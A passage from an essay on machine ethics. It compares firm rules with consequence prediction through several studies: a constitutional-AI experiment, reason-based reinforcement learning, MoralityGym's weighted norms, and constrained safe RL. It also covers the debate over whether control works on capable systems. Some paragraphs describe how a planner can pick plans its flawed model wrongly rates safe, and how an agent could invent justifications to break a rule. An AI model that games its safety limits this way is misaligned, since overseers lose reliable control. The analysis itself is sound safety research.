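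Most importantly, a rule is harder to get around with a clever justification. Suppose a burglar puts on a paramedic's jacket and describes a convincing emergency. If a robot opens the door whenever it predicts a large enough benefit, anyone who can change its predictions can fool it. If burglars learn that this works, false paramedics may soon far outnumber real ones. A rule against opening the door gives burglars no reason to try. A robot with good enough foresight might work this out and adopt the rule for its consequences. It would then have to follow the rule even when it predicted that an exception would be better, including when the robot itself, rather than a burglar, had made up the justification.

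Firm rules seem most useful where mistakes are irreversible, where others have reason to deceive the agent, or where people need to rely on what it will do. In other cases, predicting consequences probably works better.

### Four constitutions

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes fairly close to comparing the two approaches in language models. The experiment used constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using written principles (the constitution), and rewrites it. Training then uses the rewritten answers.

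Del Pinal and colleagues wrote four constitutions: a consequentialist one based on the outcomes of actions, a deontological one based on norms that hold regardless of outcomes, a virtue one based on traits such as honesty and temperance, and a "subordinate" one based on obedience to human authority. They used a large model to rewrite answers according to each constitution. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small model they had first made helpful but not safe, on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 rewritten ones.

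For each constitution, the researchers trained one "broad" model on many kinds of harmful request and two "narrow" models, one only on harassment and one only on illegal acts. They tested every model on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and asked each one whether it agreed with 360 statements typical of the four outlooks. A model could score up to 8 points for matching its constitution, based on whether it agreed with the matching statements more than with other kinds, and more than the other models did.

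| Constitution | Match, broad training | Match, narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Virtue | 8 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

Before safety training, more than 90% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Training on any of the constitutions, even narrowly, reduced that share by roughly 56 percentage points or more. Among the broadly trained models, the virtue model was the safest, the consequentialist and deontological models tied, and the subordinate model came last.

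Narrow training changed how the models ranked on safety. After training only on harassment, the consequentialist model was the safest overall. But when misinformation was left out of training, it did worse on that topic than the deontological and virtue models. This change in ranking supports Del Pinal and colleagues' conclusion that designers should test how well an ethical outlook carries over to unfamiliar cases, as well as how safe it makes a model on familiar ones.

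The experiment doesn't clearly favor either consequences or rules, and it doesn't test foresight. The consequentialist model learned to answer like someone who cares about outcomes, but its training never checked whether it could predict them. HarmBench also does little to distinguish the theories, because a model following any of them should refuse most of its requests. The agreement test does distinguish them, but agreeing with a statement about duty is much easier than doing one's duty when it requires a sacrifice. Mistral-7B also dates from 2023, and larger models might behave differently.

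The subordinate model's poor result is weak support for Softmax's case against control. HarmBench consists of people asking for harmful things, which makes it an especially hard test for a model trained to defer to people. The broad subordinate model's low match score is also partly misleading, because the model hedged so much that it rarely agreed with anything. It openly disagreed with only 5% of the statements about deference.

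### Reasons and ranked norms

Firm rules are awkward to express in reinforcement learning because everything the agent learns from is a number. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, draw on a philosophical distinction between good and bad, which come in degrees, and right and wrong, which don't. Reward also comes in degrees, so an agent that learns only from reward can treat a wrong action as one that lowers its reward, a loss that other rewards can outweigh. They also distinguish doing the right thing from doing it for a good reason. For example, someone might donate to doctors because people are dying or because it looks good. If an agent's only justification is that "it maximized the reward", we can't tell which of these motives its own resembles.

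One response is to give the agent explicit reasons. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The agent can accidentally push people off the bridge, and some people fall into the river and will drown unless it rescues them. It learns rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them", and which rule takes priority when two conflict. A moral judge, which is a program in the experiments, tells the agent when it has ignored a reason. If the agent walks past a drowning person, the judge gives it the missing rule, and the agent then applies that rule whenever someone is in the water.

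The design treats bans and duties differently. A shield can enforce the ban on pushing people by blocking forbidden actions before the agent takes them. Blocking actions can't rescue anyone, so reinforcement learning trains the agent to carry out the duty to rescue people. This division seems right. It also means the agent needs to learn consequences even to follow a rule, because it has to know which movements bring a person out of the water.

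Dargasz acknowledges that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. If rescue ranks above not pushing, the agent would push someone off the bridge for a 5% chance of saving someone else. No fixed ranking of the two rules gets both this case and the opposite one right. One of her suggestions for future work is to let expected outcomes help decide which reason takes priority.

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, give ranked norms a numerical score. They provide 98 small environments based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can save some people only by harming others. In one, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so that it kills three others, or push one bystander in front of it. Each norm gives the agent's policy a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their weighted average. With two norms and a setting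 β of 0.01 (a different β from the one for curiosity), the weights are:

w₂ = 1 and w₁ = (w₂ + 1) / β = 200

The formula gives quite different verdicts depending on which norm comes first:

| Action | Deaths | Ban on pushing first | Fewest deaths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When the ban comes first, the number of deaths matters only in choosing between the two actions that respect it. This combines a rule with a judgement about consequences, and the rule takes precedence. But the ban is still a finite penalty, which other outcomes can outweigh when the probability of breaking it is small. A 0.1% chance of pushing someone lowers the score by 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, exactly as much as one death. An agent that maximised this score would accept a slightly larger risk of pushing a bystander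 to save two people. A smaller β makes the ban stricter but never absolute.

Rosen and colleagues report that standard methods for safe reinforcement learning have key limitations in these environments. The agents have to both reach a goal and respect the norms, so they can fail because of poor learning or poor priorities.

### Prediction within limits

Since rules and predictions fail in different ways, many designs use both. The standard formula in safe reinforcement learning keeps the reward separate from the cost of breaking a rule:

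maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the policy's expected return, J_C is its expected total cost, and *d* is the limit, which stays the same however large the reward. SafeDreamer, a 2023 relative of DreamerV3, uses a world model to predict where its actions would lead, estimates their reward and cost, and searches for plans that stay within the limit. The SafeDreamer paper reports almost no violations in a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

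In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more demanding version called "guaranteed safe AI". It has a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to check whether a plan meets the specification. Ideally the verifier produces a proof, which people can check without trusting the planner. The proof would still be only about the model, and nobody yet has a verified model of something as complicated as a household.

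The limits can apply to actions or to predicted outcomes. "Never open the door to a stranger" restricts an action, so it holds even if the robot's world model is wrong, as long as the robot recognises strangers. "Never do anything with more than a 1% chance of hurting the owner" restricts an outcome. It covers dangers that nobody listed, but only as well as the world model predicts them. Rare dangers are especially hard to cover, because even a broadly competent agent can badly misjudge how likely they are.

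Planning makes such errors worse. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 dangerous plans and its model wrongly rates one in a hundred as safe. About ten get through, and if breaking the limit brings more reward, the planner will tend to choose one of them over the safe plans. A planner that considers a million dangerous plans at the same error rate has 10,000 to choose from. This is the best argument I can see for Softmax's claim that control works worse on more capable systems. However, it applies to limits that depend on the agent's own predictions, and much less to a lock the robot cannot open.

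The robot with such a lock can still help when the paramedic knocks. It can predict that the owner needs help soon, call the emergency service to confirm that the visitor is a paramedic, and ask a neighbour with a key to open the door.
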